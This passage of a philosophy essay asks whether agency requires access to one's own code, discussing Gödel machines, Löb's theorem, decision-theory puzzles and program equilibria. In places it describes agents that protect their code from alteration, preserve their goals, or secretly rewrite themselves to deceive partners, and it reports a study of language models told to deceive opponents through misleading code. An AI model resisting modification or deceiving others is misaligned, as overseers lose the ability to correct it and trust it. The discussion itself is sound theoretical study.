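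Among the agents studied, only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and invented observations would not help, because they contain no information about the outside world. It still protects its code, because it needs to go on choosing well, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions has a harder choice. It can feed itself perfectly predictable observations, but then it can't see whether anything is about to alter its code.

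Rewritable code can reduce an agent's control, which matters for step 4. If the delivery robot kept its program in memory that any passer-by could overwrite, it would have less control over its conduct. A chip that nobody, including the robot, can rewrite protects it from this. Many of the agents that Ring and Orseau describe would make an effort to obtain such a chip.

### Rewriting only after a proof

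The Gödel machine avoids bad rewrites by demanding a proof first. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out how it works:

1. It starts with a program that contains an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the world, and a proof searcher.
2. The program includes axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The utility function takes account of the time spent on computing.
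3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that construct proofs. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now would yield more utility than leaving the current program as it is.
4. When it finds such a pair, it checks that there is still time to switch at the moment the proof refers to.
5. It hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite everything in the old program, including the proof searcher.

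The description of the program can sit inside the program for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for better ones, so a proof that it should switch has to show that switching now beats waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. This keeps the machine from taking a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, every switch the machine makes meets this standard, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent.

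Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It doesn't have time to work out the ideal route to the supermarket, but it can easily prove that it will go hungry unless it changes its evening plans at once. So it makes that limited change and works out the details later.

The Gödel machine has more complete access to itself than any agent considered so far. Schmidhuber suggests that it is self-aware in a technical sense, because it can inspect and change all its behaviour. But it can't read everything directly. For example, the number that specifies which instruction the processor runs next changes while the machine is reading it, so the machine has to work out such values indirectly.

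The machine is also conservative about its goals, as Omohundro would expect, because it can replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. In some environments, it would even give up its self-access. If the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever forever as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If agency requires self-access, the machine would then stop being an agent by pursuing its goals. A defender of this view could accept that result, since people can also give up abilities on purpose, but the example suggests that an agent can value self-access purely as a means.

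The search for proofs would be extremely slow to begin with. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-constructing programs according to their starting probabilities. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions might have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search will take roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Better starting probabilities would help, and the machine could speed up its own searcher if it found a proof that this was worthwhile. (Coding agents such as the one in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* borrow the name, but they keep changes that do well in tests and don't require proofs.)

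A machine that must prove a rewrite is an improvement before making it would miss some good rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

### Löb's theorem

A more specific difficulty arises when a machine reasons about its own proofs. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let A be any statement. Someone who relies on T would naturally accept that if T proves A, then A is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T itself can't accept this in general:

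*If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.*

A proof system T can therefore prove that any proof it had of a statement A would be correct only "when it already knows the answer" (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022), meaning that T already proves A. Gödel's result about consistency is the case where A is "0 = 1". If T could prove that any proof it had of 0 = 1 would be correct, T would also prove 0 = 1.

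The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Such a sentence exists because a sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick as a quine. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Then T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves what L is equivalent to, "if T proves L, then A".
2. A proof of L is something T can check, so T also proves "T proves L".
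3. Putting these together, T proves A.
4. By the initial assumption, A is then true.

T has now proved that if T proves L, then A. This statement is L, so T has proved L. That proof can be checked within T, so T also proves that T proves L, and A follows.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that this creates a problem for agents that rewrite themselves. Suppose the delivery robot may install a new program only if it can prove that everything the program does will be safe. The new program reasons in the same system T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is better at finding proofs than the robot, so the robot can't list the program's actions in advance.

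The robot can prove that whenever the new program acts, T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action *is* safe, it needs the principle that whatever T proves about safety is true, and by Löb's theorem it can't have that principle unless it has already proved the actions safe one by one. It can't even approve an exact copy of itself on these grounds. It might be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

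An agent that keeps producing successors with goals like its own is said to tile, like a repeating pattern on a floor. To do this, it must be able to trust its successors, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to establish that trust the "Löbian obstacle."

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine then knows the statement is provable, but it can't infer that the statement is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows it will find no mistake.

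Weaver also gives a version without an assistant. The machine proves that a proof of the statement exists, but the proof is too long for it ever to write out, so it can't act on what it knows. The problem can therefore arise without any rewriting, since an agent with a fixed program also has to rely on its later reasoning whenever it makes a plan and leaves some of the details for later. *Embedded Agency* describes the general problem as how an agent can trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the same goals without predicting exactly what that self will do.

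The Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle. Schmidhuber says that the machine makes its first rewrite only if the rewrite is provably useful once all the later ones are taken into account. If the new version will rewrite itself again whenever it finds a suitable proof, the old version has to judge changes that it can't foresee. Löb's theorem blocks it from reasoning that these changes will be good because the new version will have proved them good. This doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites that the machine proves useful, but few of those may be ambitious. A change that is directly useful, such as setting out for the supermarket, is less likely to run into this obstacle.

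### Ways round the obstacle

A simple repair is to let the machine act on a proof that a statement is provable, as well as on a proof of the statement itself. Weaver shows that this deals with the assistant and with the proof that is too long to write out, but not with some general statements. T can prove that, for each number g, it can prove that g doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1. But it can't prove that *no* number encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A machine that needed the general statement would be stuck, even though it could prove that every instance is provable.

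Weaver's own solution adds the notion of a statement being "assertible", which means having a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from any statement that the statement is assertible, but no general rule allows the reverse inference. The logic is also weaker than usual, because the machine can't assume that every statement about what is assertible is either true or false. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it stays consistent as long as the original axioms are true. Designers could then permit the machine to act on anything it proves assertible. This works, but the last step comes from the designers' rule about when the machine may act, because the machine never establishes for itself that assertible statements are true.

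*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also changes the logic. Many models of agents in philosophy, computer science and game theory use standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences about themselves. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

An agent could instead trust its successors without a reason. This tends to be consistent, but it can lead to the "procrastination paradox" described in *Embedded Agency*. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, on any day it chooses. Each morning it reasons that it doesn't need to press the button that day because its future self certainly will, so it never presses it.

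Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution, since Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, so they make the choice they would have wanted to commit to before seeing their observations.

Demski and colleagues begin with an agent that selects its entire policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could modify its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then act as though it had. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's results depend only on its effective behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify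 itself. As with Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the power to rewrite itself gives the agent no advantage. But Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one decision never has to trust a later decision.

Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, but it knows that it will use the same decision rule. Under several further assumptions, it has no reason to interfere with its later actions. One assumption is that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent either estimates the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice, or overestimates it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They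 describe their theorems as preliminary sketches and accept that these assumptions are unrealistic.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. It could perhaps revise an estimate after learning that a good argument for some conclusion exists, without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody has yet designed such a reasoner clearly enough to test the idea.

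People trust their future selves on much weaker grounds. Someone who goes to university expects to leave with different opinions and better ways of reasoning. They can't prove that the new ways will be sound, and if they could predict every conclusion they would reach, there would be little point in going. They rely on other students' experience and their own past experience of learning. Requiring an agent to prove in step 4 that its changed self would reason well would exclude people as well as the delivery robot. If experience is enough, a robot that tries out small changes and keeps the ones that work can also meet the requirement.

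## How an agent with a fixed program can choose

An agent that trusts its later self expects that self to choose well. But according to the argument for self-access, an agent with a fixed program doesn't really choose. By steps 2 and 3, its program and inputs determine what it does, so it controls what it does only if it controls the program. If the program determines that the delivery robot will take the ring road, the robot seems to have nothing left to choose.

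### Deliberation as part of the program

Suppose the robot reaches a junction, and its records show 35 minutes for Mill Street and 20 for the ring road. Its planner compares the two routes, and the robot turns right, towards the ring road. Given the program and the records, it was always going to turn right. But if the records had shown 15 minutes for Mill Street, the same program would have made it turn left.

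A second robot whose steering had jammed to the right would be just as certain to turn right, but it would do so whatever was in the traffic record. Only the first robot turned right because the route was quicker.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, considers the objection that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did. Yudkowsky replies that a planning program can't reach its answer without first working out what would follow from several different actions. A programmer can't save time by making it go straight to the only action it will ever output, because finding out which action that is takes the same comparison. (For a single junction, the programmer could compare the routes beforehand and store the answer, but then the programmer would have done the deliberating.)

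On this view, deliberating is running the program. The comparison is one of the causes of the turn, even though the program and the records determine the comparison's result.

Yudkowsky explains the word "could" in a similar way. A simple planner starts from where it is and builds a list of places it knows how to reach. If it can get from the depot to the bridge, and from the bridge to the hospital, it adds the hospital to the list. The planner has to treat all its basic actions as available, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Saying that the planner could go to the hospital means that it would get there if it chose a certain series of actions. This can be true even if the planner is certain to choose something else.

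### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) takes up a harder case. Suppose a program called `world()` simulates a whole town, including a robot, and returns the time of the day's last delivery. The robot's program, `agent()`, is part of `world()`. Because `world()` has no inputs, its code alone determines what it returns. Control usually involves something that can vary, like a dial that changes an oven's temperature, so it's hard to see how the robot could control a number that the code has already fixed.

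Nesov answers that the robot can have the town's code without knowing what that code returns. It may still be able to prove statements such as "if `agent()` returns *ring road*, `world()` returns 5 p.m." and "if `agent()` returns *Mill Street*, `world()` returns 6 p.m." Statements about its own decision are unusual because the robot can make any of them true by deciding that way. By choosing the ring road, it also determines that the last delivery will be at 5 p.m.

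Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) turns this into an algorithm:

1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, `world()` returns U".
2. Find the statement with the best U.
3. Return the A in that statement.

Every step is deterministic, and the agent has the full code of itself and its world. It still compares several options, although only one of them is logically possible for it to return. By acting, the agent makes the "if" part of the statement it acts on true, while the "if" parts of the statements about the options it rejects are false.

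Slepnev's agent never overrides or rewrites anything. In simple worlds it doesn't need to inspect itself either, because it can find the proofs without looking at the code of `agent()`. This suggests that step 3 is false, at least for minimal agency. The delivery robot controls its turn by comparing routes, and it doesn't also need to control how it compares them.

A robot that could rewrite its planner still wouldn't satisfy step 3, because its existing program and inputs would have led it to make the change. By the reasoning behind step 3, it would need control over that program too, and so on back to a program it didn't write.

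### Are the options really open?

One might object that the robot could take Mill Street only if its planner ranked that street first, which the planner can't do with these records. Yudkowsky accepts this. A person standing on a cliff could jump if they chose to, even though it may be physically impossible that they will choose to. Saying that they could jump describes what would follow from a choice, not which choice their brain will make. Making the choice random wouldn't help, since a person would hardly control a random decision.

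However, "could if they chose to" doesn't capture everything people mean by "could". Someone with a severe phobia might be able to pick up a spider if they chose to but be unable to choose to, and most people would say they can't pick it up. But the phobia would stop them even if they had an excellent reason to pick up the spider, whereas the robot would turn left if that saved a minute. The robot's certainty about turning right is much more like an ordinary person's certainty that they won't jump off a cliff.

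Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) describes a stricter requirement, that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its decisions, so that nothing in its past fully determines them. The delivery robot fails this test, but a robot that can rewrite itself may be just as deterministic, so access to its own code does not help an agent meet the requirement. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) was less strict. He held that free will comes in degrees and kinds, and that useful robots will need to be designed with some of it.

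Another objection is that an agent with enough self-knowledge would not need to consider options. A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) imagined an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The agent could examine its own algorithm, see that it takes the $10 and stop there. The commenter argued that an agent that took the $5 would be a different agent, so the idea that we make conscious decisions is a "delusion".

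Nesov replied that predicting your own decision is pointless unless you use the prediction, and that a program can use it in any way. For example, a program could take the $5 whenever it predicted that it would take the $10. The commenter thought a wrong prediction only showed the need for a better way of analysing the algorithm, but no method can correctly tell such a program what it will do, for the same reason that no general predictor is right about a program that does the opposite of its forecast. An agent's prediction of its own choice is one more input to that choice, and the agent still has to decide how to respond to it.

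### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also make an agent choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* sets out in detail, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It has its own code and the code of its world, and its program is roughly this:

- Spend a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".
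- If you find such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
- Otherwise, take the 10.

This looks safe, because the 5 is really worth 5 and the 10 is really worth 10. But consider the following statement, P:

*If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0.*

In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole statement is true, whatever B is. So "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the 10. This allows the following reasoning:

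1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent will then take the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It will get 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the 10, so the second half of P is true too.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, since it has all the relevant code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the 5.

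The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the 10, and that statement is true only because it takes the 5. The proof contains no logical mistake for more thought to reveal, and since the agent never takes the 10, it never finds out what would have happened.

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, the probability that it gets $10 given that it takes the 10 is

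P(takes the 10 and gets $10) / P(takes the 10) = 0/0

which is undefined.

People handle this choice well. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might say, if asked to imagine taking the $5, that they would have to be blind to do it. This prediction is odd but harmless because it is about the option they are right to reject, whereas the formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option.

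A fixed program that read the numbers on the notes and took the larger one would get the $10 every time, without knowing anything about itself. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to have great trouble with choices like this. They use the problem to show that we don't yet understand how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. The problem is therefore weak evidence that a practical system would be harmed by inspecting its own code, but it shows that complete access to its code doesn't guarantee an agent better control over what it does.

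### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to have the agent search for proofs about what each action leads to, shortest first, and then take the better action. It will usually take the 10, since "if I take the 10, I get 10" has a very short proof. But misleading proofs can be short too. *Embedded Agency* points out that rewriting the world's code in a more complicated but equivalent way makes the straightforward proofs longer while barely affecting the length of the misleading ones, so the agent may find a misleading one first.

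Another idea is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, perhaps because its hardware could fail. The probabilities of outcomes given each action are then well defined, but they can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning. It may therefore keep going left even if the road on the right is perfectly good.

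The agent could instead take a random action now and then and learn from the results. This works only if it can't predict when it will do so. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one. Garrabrant notes in the 2018 discussion that an agent with no reset button will sometimes try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

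An agent that learns from random actions may also learn the wrong lesson. *Embedded Agency* describes someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or regards it as a freak event. But the interviewer would see a settled habit of stealing in the code and reject the applicant. An applicant who learned about stealing only from random thefts would wrongly conclude that it is worthwhile.

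Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) proposes a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. A sound proof system (one that proves only true statements) therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the 10. This blocks the misleading proof that taking the 10 yields 0, because the system can also prove that taking the 10 yields 10, and the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take it.

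Slepnev's version needs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, and no real machine has one. It also fails if some action has no provable result. Garrabrant adds that the rule can fail if the agent's prover skips steps. Such a prover might never produce the statement "I take the 5", which would trigger the rule, but still produce "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and use that to complete the same circular reasoning.

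Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the problem also arises when one program evaluates another. Suppose a program can output *High*, *Medium* or *Low*, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs *Low*. Because it provably doesn't output *Medium*, one can prove anything about what happens if it does, including that it gets 3. A method that looks for proofs of the best outcome may therefore recommend *Medium* when *High* is better. They ask whether it makes sense to wonder what would happen if this program "chose" *High*, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. If choosing means comparing options, neither the program nor the rock chooses, but the delivery robot does, even though its program is also fixed.

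Random actions and the chicken rule both work partly by keeping the agent from knowing its decision before making it. This is a difficulty for step 4, the claim that inspecting one's decision procedure is part of controlling it. It seems an agent can know a lot about its procedure and still control what it does, but only if it doesn't treat its decision as an already established fact.

### Newcomb's problem

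In some situations an agent would do much better if it could rewrite itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both.

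| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each action by what it would cause. When the agent chooses, the money is already in box B or it isn't. Taking both boxes can't change that and adds $1,000 either way, so a causal agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

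Suppose that the causal agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it. Rewriting itself to take only box B would cause the predictor to fill the box, so the agent should do it by its own standards. It would gain $979,000 on average and should be willing to pay nearly that much to do so. After the predictor has left, the same rewrite would gain it nothing and cost it $1,000.

The agent benefits from rewriting itself only if it also gives up the power, or the inclination, to reverse the change. If it changed its rule for choosing boxes but kept its old way of reasoning and its power to rewrite itself, it would change the rule back as soon as the predictor left. A good predictor would foresee this and leave box B empty.

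Many philosophers think that taking both boxes is rational and that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A predictor could also reward people for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards agents only for which boxes they will take, however they reason. The case for rewriting doesn't depend on who is right, since even an agent that thinks taking both boxes is rational has reason to commit to taking only one before the prediction is made.

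### How far rewriting helps

Being able to rewrite itself doesn't solve every problem for an agent that follows causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein consider such an agent when it will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it gets the chance only after the copying, its preferences are the same, but each of the two treats the other's choice as something it can't affect, so neither rewrites itself and both defect.

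In another of their cases, a blackmailer has a copy of an agent's original code and can predict from it what the agent will do. He also has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would then pay him $100 million to disable it. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If the blackmailer could tell from the original code that the agent would take this chance, he would leave it alone. But a causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what the blackmailer concludes from the old code, so it doesn't rewrite itself. If it expects the blackmail to go ahead, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because refusing would cost it at least $150 million and giving in only $100 million.

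An agent with a suitable fixed program has none of these difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output that would have the best results if its decision procedure and every accurate model of it produced that output. Such an agent takes only box B and cooperates with its copy without first rewriting or binding itself. Nesov makes a similar point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a program that looks nothing like the agent's but always gives the same output. If the agent can prove that the two outputs match, it will consider how its decision affects both its own action and the prediction.

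Even a causal agent might take one box without changing its code. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor that simulates the agent, so the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely and wants the real agent to get as much money as possible. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500.

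An agent with a fixed program can also keep to a plan when abandoning it would bring an immediate gain. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses only 25 cents. An agent that follows updateless decision theory never shows the card, because it would have committed to that before the draw.

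The drawback is that the earlier self has to foresee every situation, which no real agent can do. The ability to rewrite its procedure could help an agent a great deal when something unforeseen happens. This supports the weaker conclusion that self-access can add to an agent's control. In Newcomb's problem, though, rewriting helps by correcting a procedure that didn't suit the situation. A robot built with a suitable procedure would do just as well with its program on a read-only chip.

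### Programs that read each other

An agent can also do better because it cannot rewrite itself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stayed the same.

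In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect. Tennenholtz's programs can avoid this. One example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result that a single game between such programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

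CliqueBot is fragile, since one extra space in the other program would make it defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more flexible program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If two DupocBots can search through long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. The reasoning is closely related to Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the wrong note.

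Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. If the probability of that is 0.1 at each step, the chain takes about ten steps on average.

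All of this relies on the code that a program shows being the code it runs. Suppose the partner can show CliqueBot and then secretly replace it with a program that always defects. If the chance that it does this is q, a player who submits CliqueBot gets

2(1 − q) + 0 × q

on average, while a player who always defects gets 1. Cooperating is worthwhile only if q is less than one half. But a self-interested partner would always make the switch, because it would then get 3 rather than 2. The player should therefore defect, and both end up with 1. Duclaux and colleagues' general model gives the same result: if programs learn nothing about each other, the players are back in the original game.

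A partner that couldn't rewrite itself would have got 2. One that can secretly rewrite itself gets one point less, even if it means to cooperate, because the other player can't know its intention.

Rewriting is much less of a problem when it happens in the open. A program can make a reliable commitment even if its owner can replace it later, as long as everyone can see which program is running now. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs to play such games over ten rounds. The models could revise their programs between rounds after seeing their opponents' submissions, but the programs read each other's current code before playing each round. Models instructed to deceive their opponents, for instance through misleading code, did not do substantially better than those opponents.

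An agent may even do worse because it can read and adapt to others. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A person plays against a program that can predict them perfectly. The person reasons that the program will adapt to whatever they write, so they write 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. A simple robot whose read-only chip made it write 9 could exploit the program in the same way, although two such robots playing each other would get nothing.

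These cases show that an agent can benefit from lacking self-access, but not that lacking it makes something more of an agent. A person who gives their car keys to a friend before a party also benefits from being unable to drive home, but they chose to give up the keys. The delivery robot could be a trustworthy partner for any robot able to read its chip, but its makers committed it to its program without giving it a choice.

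## Whether agency requires reflecting on and overriding one's motives

Someone who hands over their car keys before a party expects to want to drive home later. They have thought about that desire, decided not to act on it, and made sure they can't. The delivery robot, by contrast, ranks routes by speed, and no part of its program evaluates whether speed should be the criterion.

This suggests a better version of the argument for self-access, based on motives rather than code. It holds that an agent controls its conduct only if it can consider a motive, decide whether to be moved by it, and act on that decision. People do this without reading or editing their neurons, so the argument no longer rules them out as agents along with the robot.

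### The wasp that repeats itself

The usual illustration is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. Then she comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. According to a popular account by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

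In *Sphex*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quotes this account and calls the wasp's condition "sphexishness". He proposes that consciousness is the highest possible degree of the opposite quality. Daniel Dennett used the story in his 1984 book *Elbow Room* to express a common fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that retellings had left out most of the evidence. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, but he also reported that wasps in a second colony of the same species soon learned to drag the cricket straight in, some of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on several days, and each time she stopped checking after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge's likely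 source mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

In the most systematic test Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 positions around the nest, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the check all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow, and wasps of some species go inside partly to turn round.

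So the real wasp is a poor example of a creature that can't stop its routine. The imaginary wasp is still useful, because we can ask what she would need to be able to stop.

### Overriding without reflecting

A Sphex wasp that rechecks her burrow each time her prey is moved could break out of the loop with a counter that skipped the check after the fifth repeat. The counter would override the routine without reflecting on it. Similarly, a robot's watchdog routine can cut out its route planner without either routine assessing the other.

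An override can also get stuck repeating itself. If roadworks block the robot's street all week and the robot keeps no record of them, then every morning the planner will take it there and the watchdog will send it home. A second watchdog could count the wasted mornings, but a patient experimenter could probably find a loop that the second one missed.

Not every override increases an agent's control. Someone who decides to hold their breath for as long as possible will eventually gasp, because a reflex stops the decision from determining what they do. That is an override by the definition used so far, but it doesn't give the person more control. An override does that only if the part of the person that prevails is in some sense the one that represents them. A theory of self-governance has to explain which part that is.

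An account of agency also has to distinguish control from causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and illustrates the distinction by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but can't correct it after letting go, whereas a drone pilot can correct the drone's flight throughout. The delivery robot's makers are more like the thrower, because they caused its program but the robot makes all the corrections once it leaves the depot.

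### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*) gives the best-known account of which part of someone's motivation represents the person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand it, without wanting the craving to move them to act. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to move them to act, as when a student wants to be moved by the desire to work and not by the desire to watch television.

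Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to be his will, so he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

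None of the three has free will in Frankfurt's sense, which is the freedom to have the will one wants. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, tests for this with two conditions: the person has the will they want, and they would have had a different will if they had wanted it. The willing addict meets the first condition but not the second. Frankfurt still thinks the addict takes the drug freely, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

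Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions make someone a person. He defines wantons as *agents* who lack these volitions, and he includes very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires. The wasp and the delivery robot are wantons if they have desires. Frankfurt says that wantons can reason and deliberate about how to get what they want. His theory therefore doesn't cover what a thing needs to be an agent.

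The unwilling addict also shows that someone can reflect on a motive without being able to override it. He cannot stop his craving, but Frankfurt still counts him as a person because he has a settled view about it.

This theory doesn't require an agent to have access to its own code. Suppose the robot's makers give it two aims, speed and quiet, and a routine that puts quiet first when the robot chooses a route near the hospital. The routine represents the robot's aims, ranks them and stops one from taking effect, and it could run on a chip that the robot can neither read nor alter. Most people would object that the robot has only acquired another rule and doesn't care which aim it follows. That seems right, but letting the robot read the rule wouldn't make it care either.

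### Korsgaard on acting for reasons

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, connects reflection with action itself. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a strong impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. According to *Reflective deliberation*, Stanford lecture notes on the book, this means that inclinations never force us to act, because we decide whether to go along with them. Treating a desire as a reason means endorsing it, which requires some conception of who one is, perhaps as a parent or a doctor, and ultimately as a human being. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, Korsgaard concludes that someone with no such conception would have no reasons and "could then not act at all".

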